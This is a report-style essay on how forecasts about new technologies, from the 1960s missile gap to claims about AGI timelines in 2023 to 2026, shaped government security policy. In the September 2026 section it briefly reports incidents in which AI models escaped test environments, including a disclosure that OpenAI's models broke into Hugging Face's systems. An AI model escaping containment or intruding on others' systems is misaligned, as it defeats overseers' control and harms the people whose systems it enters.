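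Eisenhower had turned down much of the Gaither panel's programme, although he sped up work on missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast. The September estimate did not reverse this expansion. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. He blamed the lack of accurate information in 1961 rather than the decision itself.

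The agencies corrected their estimate of Soviet missile strength within a year or so of the first satellite photographs, but US missile spending barely changed. Officials had some reason to continue it in 1961. The agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 by mid-1964. But the promise-requirement cycle was probably at work too, since by then Minuteman had its own factories, schedules and supporters in Congress.

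### The MAUD report, 1941

In the spring of 1940 the British government asked a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, whether anyone could build an atomic bomb in time to use it in the war. In July 1941 the committee reported that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief" but had since concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT (MAUD Committee, 1941).

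Other physicists could check the reasoning. Above a critical amount of uranium-235, a chain reaction multiplies fast enough to cause an explosion, so a bomb needs only two pieces, each too small to explode, and a gun to fire them together. The hard part was getting the material, because uranium-235 makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. The committee proposed to separate it by pumping a uranium gas through very fine gauze, and estimated that a plant costing £5 million could produce about a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month.

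The MAUD Committee's date for the bomb came from the chemicals company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). After consulting an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers, ICI estimated that a plant could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The committee added the condition that "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" arose. ICI could expect to help build the plant, and its research director, Wallace Akers, went on to run the British project. The physicist Patrick Blackett, a member of the committee, accepted that the bomb was feasible but thought the schedule far too optimistic.

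Churchill approved the project within weeks. A draft of the report also reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an account of the American programme, the draft arrived a few days after an American study had disappointed Bush. Until then American scientists had given much of their attention to other uses of uranium. Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, had suggested that the quickest military use might be to scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, no earlier than 1943. After the British findings arrived, Compton's committee did its own calculations and concluded in November 1941 that a bomb was feasible and that an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years.

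The first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, used a plutonium bomb. Three weeks later the United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It contained roughly 140 pounds of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The British committee had underestimated both figures. It had also badly underestimated the cost. Its estimate of £5 million was about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate, while the American plant that used the gas method cost around $500 million, though it was much larger.

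The first test came in July 1945, about 18 months after the forecast date of the end of 1943, but the forecasters were not responsible for the whole error. The committee had warned that any considerable delay in starting would push the date back by the same amount, and General Leslie Groves did not take charge of the American project until September 1942. Counted from Groves's appointment, the 29 months in the British forecast would have ended in February 1945, five months before the test. This calculation favours the forecasters, since scientists were already working on the bomb before Groves took over and the Americans spent far more than the British had planned.

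Groves's own forecast was much better. At the end of 1944, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he reported that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb, the type later tested in New Mexico, by late spring. He expected enough material for a test in early July and a gun-type bomb by about 1 August. Both dates were right to within about two weeks. The plants were already running when he wrote, so he could calculate from their output.

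The British report was right about the physics but too optimistic about the schedule, and acting on it was still reasonable. The proposed plant would have cost less than Britain spent on the war in a single day. The committee also argued that the work would have value if the war ended first, since no nation would want to be without such a weapon. Even the final bill of about $2 billion was under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. The fear that Germany was close to a bomb, which the British scientists shared, gave the project much of its urgency but was mistaken. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, and Allied investigators established this only in late 1944.

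### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, decided in the early 1980s that computer chips, new computer designs and artificial intelligence were ready to advance together. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the main history of what followed. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before it was finished, and it is critical of the agency in places, which makes it more credible than an official history would be.

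Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote the first proposal in September 1982 and justified the cost by pointing to Japan. The Japanese government had announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers that could reason, and Kahn wrote that Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on this kind of AI. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted something more concrete to show Congress and insisted on military applications with dates attached, although Kahn thought nobody could predict what research would produce.

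Congress was easily persuaded. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whose work DARPA had long funded, told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA as one possible way to respond to Japan. He had co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which received money from the programme. A senior congressional aide told Cooper that DARPA should spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year.

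Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and privately concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told Roland and Shiman, and he admitted that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. He believed in the programme, but he argued for it with a claim about a rival's timeline that he thought was false.

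DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (October 1983) estimated that the programme would cost about $600 million over its first five years and chose three applications: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle that could travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, a "pilot's associate" (software that would advise a fighter pilot in flight), and a system to help a naval commander manage a battle. DARPA estimated that the vehicle alone would need computers at least 250 times faster than the best of the day, and much smaller.

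The schedule for the vehicle was negotiated. The programme manager, Clint Kelly, asked specialists in computer vision what they could achieve and by when, and then, in his words, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and Kelly settled on milestones that he thought too easy and they thought too hard. This roughly fits the certainty trough, in which the people closest to the work are the most doubtful. Frederick Brooks, who had led IBM's best-known software project, and Robert Everett, president of the defence research company Mitre, also doubted that AI was ready. Both sat on the Pentagon panel that reviewed the programme, but their objections appeared deep inside a report that came out in December 1984, after funding had begun.

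In May 1985 the vehicle drove 1,016 metres along a paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour. This was slower than walking pace, although DARPA claimed it was 100 times faster than any earlier driverless vehicle. Progress after that was harder than expected. Shadows, tyre-tracked dirt and sunlight on polished pebbles all caused problems for the cameras. The engineers increasingly built the vehicle to pass the next public demonstration rather than to develop more general abilities.

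DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle. It also cancelled the pilot's associate, after that project had produced some useful components. The larger goal of "machine intelligence" faded away. The programme's software for copying human experts never became the general-purpose tool that the other projects needed, so in the late 1980s DARPA turned to raw computing speed. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, after the agency had spent $1,000,417,775.68.

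The programme did have successes. Its work on speech recognition and understanding written language met or exceeded its 1983 goals. The Navy received two planning systems that it found useful. A logistics program called DART helped the US military move forces for the 1991 Gulf War, and some of its supporters said it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. DARPA also gave university researchers a way to have their own chips made, and helped show that computers with thousands of processors could work, although programmers found them very hard to use.

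Even the driverless vehicle proved possible. In 2005, twelve years after the programme closed, five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 212-kilometre desert race, and the winner averaged about 31 kilometres an hour. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without producing the reasoning machines that had alarmed Congress, which confirmed Cooper's private judgement of the Japanese.

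Nobody outside DARPA established how well the programme had done. In 1993 Congress's audit office criticised the agency for favouring hardware while the software remained primitive, but Congress did not ask what had become of the original goals. Roland and Shiman suspected that the programme had always been "a triumph of packaging over substance", but thought it had probably spent its money as well as most government research does.

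### What separated the cases

| | Independent evidence | A mechanism others could check | Whether the forecasters' budgets depended on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile gap** | Satellite photographs, from 1960 | No, because the answer depended on Soviet decisions | Heavily for the Air Force, much less for the CIA |
| **MAUD report** | American physicists repeated the calculations within months | Yes for the bomb, no for the date | Little for most of the physicists, more for ICI |
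| **Strategic Computing** | Mainly the programme's own demonstrations | Partly: anyone could time the vehicle, but nobody had defined machine intelligence | Directly, for DARPA and the researchers it funded |

Independent evidence did the most to correct errors. After seeing satellite photographs, the Air Force cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missiles for mid-1961 from 200 to about 50, though its intelligence chief still argued for a higher number than anyone else. No one collected comparable evidence about Japanese computing for Congress, so legislators relied on Feigenbaum and Cooper. Today, outside evaluators such as METR can test the AI models that companies give them access to, but they may know little about unreleased ones, much as analysts in 1961 had good photographs of about half the places they needed to see.

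A checkable mechanism gives good reason to believe that a technology is possible, but much less reason to believe a forecast of when it will arrive. The physicists could calculate that a bomb would explode, but not how long it would take to build an industry for separating uranium, for which they relied on a company's estimate. Those who argue from AI's scaling laws have a measured trend, which is more than DARPA had in 1983, but they have no equivalent of critical mass from which to calculate how much computing power would make a system generally intelligent.

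Forecasters' interests are a poorer guide to accuracy than they might seem. The Air Force, ICI and DARPA all made errors that favoured their budgets, but the CIA, with much less at stake, overestimated the Soviet force at least sixfold. The Army and Navy, which had a motive to give a low figure, came closest in 1960 but were still too high. The forecasts that held up best came from Compton's committee in November 1941 and from Groves at the end of 1944. Groves had good reason to sound optimistic, but he also had the production figures.

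These three cases were chosen because they are famous, well documented and different from one another, so they cannot show what share of all such forecasts come true. Even if they were a random sample and only the MAUD report counted as a success, one success in three would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. The cases can help an official decide what to ask about an AI forecast, but not estimate how likely it is to be right.

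## Where timeline claims have entered security policy, 2023 to 2026

Governments have released far fewer records on AI than on the missile gap, so outsiders must judge the influence of a timeline claim from laws, published plans and public statements. A claim influenced a decision if the law or plan cites it, if officials say it did, or if the decision followed the claim and other explanations don't fully account for it. The most common other explanations are competition with China, which gives officials a reason to act whatever timeline they believe, and abilities that AI systems have already shown.

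Each episode below gets a grade for the claim's influence on policy. Influence is *documented* where there is a citation or an official's statement. It is *probable* where there is neither but other explanations don't adequately account for the decision, and *possible* where officials could easily have made the same decision without the claim. It is *not shown* where no matching decision followed.

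Even documented influence can be misleading, since an official may cite a useful forecast without believing it. Cooper cited Japan's computing project to Congress while privately thinking its researchers were on the wrong path. A minister may also change course after a closed briefing and leave no public record of why.

### Biological weapons, July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Anthropic had studied the question with biosecurity specialists for six months and found that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or search results. The AI models of the day could supply part of that knowledge, though unreliably. Amodei based his estimate on extrapolating from those models to the ones he expected next. He asked for mandatory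 testing of new models, better protection of the AI chip supply chain, and funding for research on measuring what models can do.

Three months later President Biden signed an executive order that addressed many of the same issues. It required companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological data. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that would make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons, which was almost exactly Amodei's concern.

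However, the White House had already announced on 21 July, four days before the hearing, that it was drafting an order. It also announced that seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had promised to have independent experts test their models for biological and cyber risks. Anthropic's staff may well have made the same argument in private. The public testimony can't have started the drafting, but it could have influenced the order.

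Some officials came to believe in short timelines. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected something like AGI within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. His statement is evidence of what one senior official believed, but not of who persuaded him. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

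### A Manhattan Project for AGI, November 2024

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI the top recommendation of its 2024 report. By AGI it meant systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating, DX, which obliges a supplier to fill an order before any other.

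The commissioners gave no date or probability for AGI, but they implied that it was fairly near, since a race would make little sense otherwise. Their main argument was that China might get there first, and one of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found little in the report to support this. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek did describe AGI as their goal, but so did American ones, and a company's goal doesn't show that the state has a programme to build AGI.

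The best-known reply came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that the United States could not hide a project on that scale and that China would not wait for it to succeed. If Chinese leaders thought the winner would gain lasting military dominance, they would have strong reason to sabotage the work by hacking the computers that train the models or, in the extreme, bombing the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They thought it could keep the peace if each side knew the other could sabotage its work.

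One weakness of the argument is that a government can threaten only what it can find, and a training run spread over ordinary commercial data centres is much harder to identify than a secret town in the desert. For judging influence, it matters more that both sides expected AI that could upset the military balance, though they proposed opposite policies in response.

Congress did not fund the programme. Money was probably not the obstacle, since the original Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's prices and the four largest American technology companies spent over $200 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2024. Given that spending, a legislator could reasonably have asked what a government project would add. In November 2025 Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a new programme that gives scientists access to AI tools, supercomputers and federal data, to the Manhattan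 Project. The mission's purpose is scientific research rather than AGI, and American politicians have made such comparisons for decades. There is documentary evidence that the expectation of AGI influenced the commission's advice, but not that it influenced Congress.

### Anthropic's date and the AI Action Plan, 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic responded to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan with a submission in which it forecast that powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. About ten thousand others also responded. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, and Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. The two documents overlap, but in most of those places the administration had its own reasons for what it recommended.

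| What Anthropic asked for | What the plan contained | Why the White House might have done it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models for national security risks | A federal centre to evaluate the leading models together with their developers | The Biden administration had created the centre in 2023, and Trump's officials had already renamed and kept it |
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Location checks on exported chips and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines | Both parties in Congress had pressed for stricter enforcement |
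| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Faster permits for data centres and power plants, without that target | Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office |
| Faster adoption of AI by the government | Many measures to speed it up | The White House had already issued instructions on this in April |

The short timeline mattered most to the request on chips. Every advanced chip sold to China might matter if powerful AI was two years away, but today's chips would be obsolete by the time it arrived if it was twenty years away. Yet a little over a week before the plan came out, the administration told Nvidia it could resume selling its H20 chip to China, after blocking those sales in April. In December, Trump agreed to sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

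The plan gives no date for powerful AI, so its measures could have been a response to many different forecasts, or to none. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and one of the officials behind the plan, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out wrong. That makes it hard to argue that such a forecast shaped the plan. Anthropic may have influenced individual measures, but it has not been shown that its predicted date did. In January 2026 Semafor reported that Amodei was again warning that powerful AI could be two years away, and again asking for controls on chip exports to China.

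### A Pentagon committee on AGI

In December 2025 Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The act required the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse how technologies that could lead to AGI are forecast to develop, assess what China, Russia and other rivals are doing about AGI, and propose how the armed forces should adopt such systems while keeping people in control.

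The statute shows that AGI forecasts influenced policy, but only in a limited sense. Legislators named AGI and told the Pentagon to study forecasts of it, which they would hardly have done if nobody had been predicting it. But they named no company and endorsed no date. Competition was also plainly among their reasons, since the committee also has to assess rivals' work.

The law also ends the Pentagon's AGI committee on 31 December 2027. The date Anthropic gave in 2025 falls within the committee's term, but Legg's 2028 and Hassabis's 2028 or 2029 come after it. If either Legg or Hassabis is right, the committee will have ended shortly before AGI arrives.

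The committee has until 31 January 2027 to report to Congress, so outsiders can so far judge little except its mandate. Meanwhile, the department has continued to make decisions about AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the newest commercial models reach military users within 30 days of public release. In October, Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* on a bill that would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Both measures concern existing models, and neither depends on when AGI will arrive.

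### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several prominent technology executives had objected. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

The signed order invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had lobbied for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the text forbids interpreting the arrangement as a licensing or clearance requirement. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National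 Security Agency, must also help set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and the operators of power grids and hospitals can find and fix software flaws.

A model that already existed most likely prompted the order. In the spring Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, wrote that Mythos had partly inspired the May draft. In *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding also linked the signed order to increased attention to the cyber abilities of leading models. The order's scope fits this account, because it applies to models above a threshold of cyber ability, whenever they appear.

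Forecasts may have played a smaller part in the order. Anthropic had warned that other developers would soon be able to match Mythos. Officials who expected Mythos to remain unique would have had only one model to deal with and little need for a standing procedure. Still, demonstrated abilities nearly explain the order without forecasts.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House when it expected powerful AI and asked for national security testing. Officials kept the testing centre they had inherited, which already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before release. Fifteen months later, after Mythos, Trump invited every developer with a model above the cyber threshold to give the government early access, although his administration still prided itself on not burdening the industry with regulation. Other things had also changed by then, but the demonstration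 of Mythos seems to have influenced policy more than Anthropic's prediction had.

The industry's clearest effect on the order came from ordinary lobbying. Executives wanted less time for government review, and the order allowed one third as much as the draft had.

### September 2026

The heads of the leading companies were asking for regulation well before September. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published plans within five weeks of one another in early summer (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). All three wanted independent testing of the most capable models before release and a single American-led body to set standards. Amodei wanted that body to be a federal agency that could block a release.

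In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing that work. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

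#### The resignation and the reaction in Congress

On 8 September Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and claimed that the people building AI feared it could kill everyone by 2030. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. At least two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

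Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described their proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had introduced with a Republican to require a switch that lets a person shut an AI system down. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session.

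Sanders cited the insiders' warning, saying that the people who build the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. On the test used here, that counts as documented influence on his proposal. But he had called for AI safeguards before, so Coxon may have affected the timing of his bill more than its content. Some legislators were skeptical. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

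No law followed, but this is weaker evidence of disbelief among lawmakers than it seems. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess and the November elections, and the Republican leadership had already scheduled a bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI regulation as a task for 2027, if they won a majority.

#### Amodei's essay and the endorsements

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that summer's incidents had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage,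 perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access to their offices and systems that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with government help because some agreements between competitors could be illegal. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

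Amodei ranked international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. A requirement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quoted his comparison with Cold War treaties, which capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison leaves out that by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Neither the United States nor China can yet count the other's training runs this way.

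Altman called resident evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. The day before, he had told *Fortune* that he favoured a coordinated slowdown. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, also backed Amodei. Before Coxon resigned, Hassabis had already supported giving society the ability to slow down, as a researcher who signed the July statement noted in her comment on it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, thought the fears were overblown. Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

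The companies agreed on less than the headlines implied, so legislators had no single industry position to follow. Amodei thought that a coordinated slowdown would need government support. Altman welcomed federal standards but thought that OpenAI could act without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of a bipartisan Senate negotiation on AI regulation, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that it would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

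#### The United Nations

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". He had already called the danger to humanity a hoax on social media, and had hinted at penalties against AI companies, naming Amodei. More than 20 countries, mostly European, had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, without the support of the United States or China (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

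The next day Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council at a session France had organised. Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, and asked for international standards and quick, accurate reports of incidents. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Neither asked governments to halt development. Both said their companies would slow down when safety required it, though ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that each company had released new models in the previous week. The releases were consistent with Amodei's essay, which had ruled out any halt to training or technical progress, but they made the appeal easier to dismiss.

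Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about controlling AI did not justify halting work on it or setting up international bodies to restrain it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against small groups of countries that force others to take sides, and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives. He said they were warning in stark terms that they could not prevent disaster alone, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He added that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

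Miliband's statement is the clearest case of influence in the six episodes, because a minister explained a policy by pointing to the companies' warning. But Britain was already inclined that way, having hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up a government institute to test models.

The British plan became more definite on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. This was close to the first reason in Amodei's essay, published eleven weeks earlier. Burnham has not promised early legislation at home, and he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

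#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it sets out four levels of checks on the companies, including review by outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards. Trump described it as "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it mentions future laws or regulations. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Amodei called the accord only "a start".

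Basu described the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. On that reading, past incidents were reason enough for it, without any forecast. Amodei's essay may also have contributed, since he had proposed resident evaluators and the accord included outside evaluators. The September warnings may have influenced the accord.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had called the danger a hoax, but now used the name that AI companies give to the technology they warn about. He also said AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He had accepted the companies' promise and rejected their warning, although Amodei bases both on the same evidence.

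#### Why the warning landed

Prominent people, including Altman, Musk and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already warned that AI might end humanity. Few governments changed course, and the open letter of 2023 did not produce a pause. Coxon was much less famous and made broadly similar claims, so something other than the claims must explain the reception Coxon got. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, pointed to news coverage of AI systems breaking out of their tests, the public's own experience with AI agents, and Anthropic's approaching stock market launch. This fits the pattern in the June order, where warnings had more effect once people had seen something similar happen.

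### Speed and restraint

Critics of the AI industry often suspect that governments listen to companies when they ask for speed but ignore them when they ask for restraint. The six episodes allow a rough comparison, but they are too few to confirm or rule this out, and five are mainly American.

| What the speakers wanted | Direction | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| A national programme to reach AGI first (2024) | Speed | Congress did not fund it |
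| More power for AI and faster government adoption (2025) | Speed | The White House did both, as it had planned to |
| Testing for biological risks (2023) | Restraint | Biden ordered reports within three months; Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Tighter controls on chips to China (2025) | Restraint on a rival | The White House tightened enforcement but allowed more sales |
| A slower, internationally agreed pace (2026) | Restraint | The United States refused, and Britain agreed to seek common standards |

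The table leaves out the Pentagon committee, which serves both aims, and the June order, which responded mainly to a model that already existed. The simple version of the suspicion is wrong, because Biden acted quickly on a warning and the boldest proposal for speed made no progress in Congress. The government's existing aims seem to have mattered more than whether a request was for speed or caution. A forecast that powerful AI is near can be used to argue for building power stations or for inspecting laboratories, and each administration used it to support the policy it already had.

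A narrower version of the suspicion is better supported for the United States since January 2025. Companies got the power stations and permits they asked for, but when they or others asked for restraint, the result was usually voluntary, shorter than first proposed, or both.

Part of the reason may be that one government can speed up alone, but a slowdown works only if the main rivals join in. This difference would matter even if officials found the two kinds of claim equally credible. Suppose that three governments hear the same claim and each has an independent 50 percent chance of acting on it, whether it favors speeding up or slowing down. The chance that at least one speeds up is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, which is seven times the chance that all three slow down (0.5³, or 12.5 percent). Real governments watch each other, so their choices are not independent, and if one starts to race,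 others will probably follow.

The promise-requirement cycle explains the race reasonably well. Fear of falling behind turns a rival's promise into an obligation, as it did with high-definition television, and in 2026 both Trump and Kratsios put American leadership ahead of the companies' warnings. The cycle explains two other results less well. Congress did nothing after the commission proposed racing China to AGI, although conditions for the cycle should have been ideal. Britain took up a warning that offered it no advantage over anyone.

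Another explanation fits more of the record. Timeline claims seem so far to have done more to get a subject onto government agendas than to determine what governments do about it. Where influence on a government is documented, the decisions were small: a committee with a two-year life and an item on the G20's agenda. On larger decisions, such as selling chips to China and refusing a slowdown, governments went against what the forecasters asked. Congress has not yet made a commitment based on a forecast date for AGI comparable to its expansion of the missile force in the 1960s, which rested partly on a wrong estimate.

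## Restate the claim as a forecast that can be checked

An official who hears a timeline claim should start by writing it down again as a forecast, in a sentence or two that the speaker would accept. The restatement has five parts:

1. the event that the speaker predicts
2. the date by which it will happen
3. the probability
4. any conditions the speaker attached
5. whether the speaker is reporting a belief ("I expect this") or a possibility ("I can't rule this out")

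Nobody can score a claim that lacks an event, a date or a probability, so the official should ask the speaker for whichever is missing. The conditions and the fifth part keep the scoring fair. A speaker who only said something could happen hasn't made a mistake if it never does.

American intelligence analysts already work under a similar rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203, requires them to address the "likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome". They must also state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. An official can reasonably ask the same of a company that wants the government to act on its forecast.

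### Words in place of numbers

Most speakers use a word instead of a probability. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, describes a 1951 estimate in which he and his colleagues called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 percent, which startled the man, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent. No attack came, and because the board had never agreed on what the phrase meant, nobody could tell whether the estimate had been a good one.

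Kent drew up a chart that matched a few phrases to percentages, but he never persuaded the agencies to adopt it. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave ordinary language a bogus precision.

More than a decade after the Yugoslavia estimate, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers who had put percentages on common expressions. Wark counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of people chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer. "Likely" met that standard, with 83 percent of analysts close to 70 percent. "Could" did not, because only 60 percent of analysts and 56 percent of policy officers came close to its most common value, 50 percent. Where the two groups differed, the policy officers usually gave the lower figure, so a warning could weaken between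 the analyst and the person who had to act on it. Respondents also disagreed about dates, with some taking "the next few years" to mean two to three years and others two to five.

Wark ran the survey informally, and he suspected that many people who disliked putting numbers on words had not replied. Even so, his results are close to Kent's chart and to the ranges ICD 203 now prescribes.

| Expression | Kent's chart | Wark's survey | ODNI's standard |
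|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 95–99% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 60–80% | 55–80% |
| About even | 40–60% | – | 45–55% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–45% |
| Almost certainly not, almost no chance | 2–12% | – | 1–5% |
| Could, might | No odds | No agreement | Not on the list |

Kent noted in a footnote that "could" can describe a capability as well as a chance. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they have the engineers for it, with no evidence that anyone has started. Strictly, "may" means only that the chance is above zero, but 73 percent of Wark's analysts put it between 40 and 60 percent. A company can therefore write that a disaster "may" happen, mean 2 percent, and leave a reader thinking the chance is about 50 percent.

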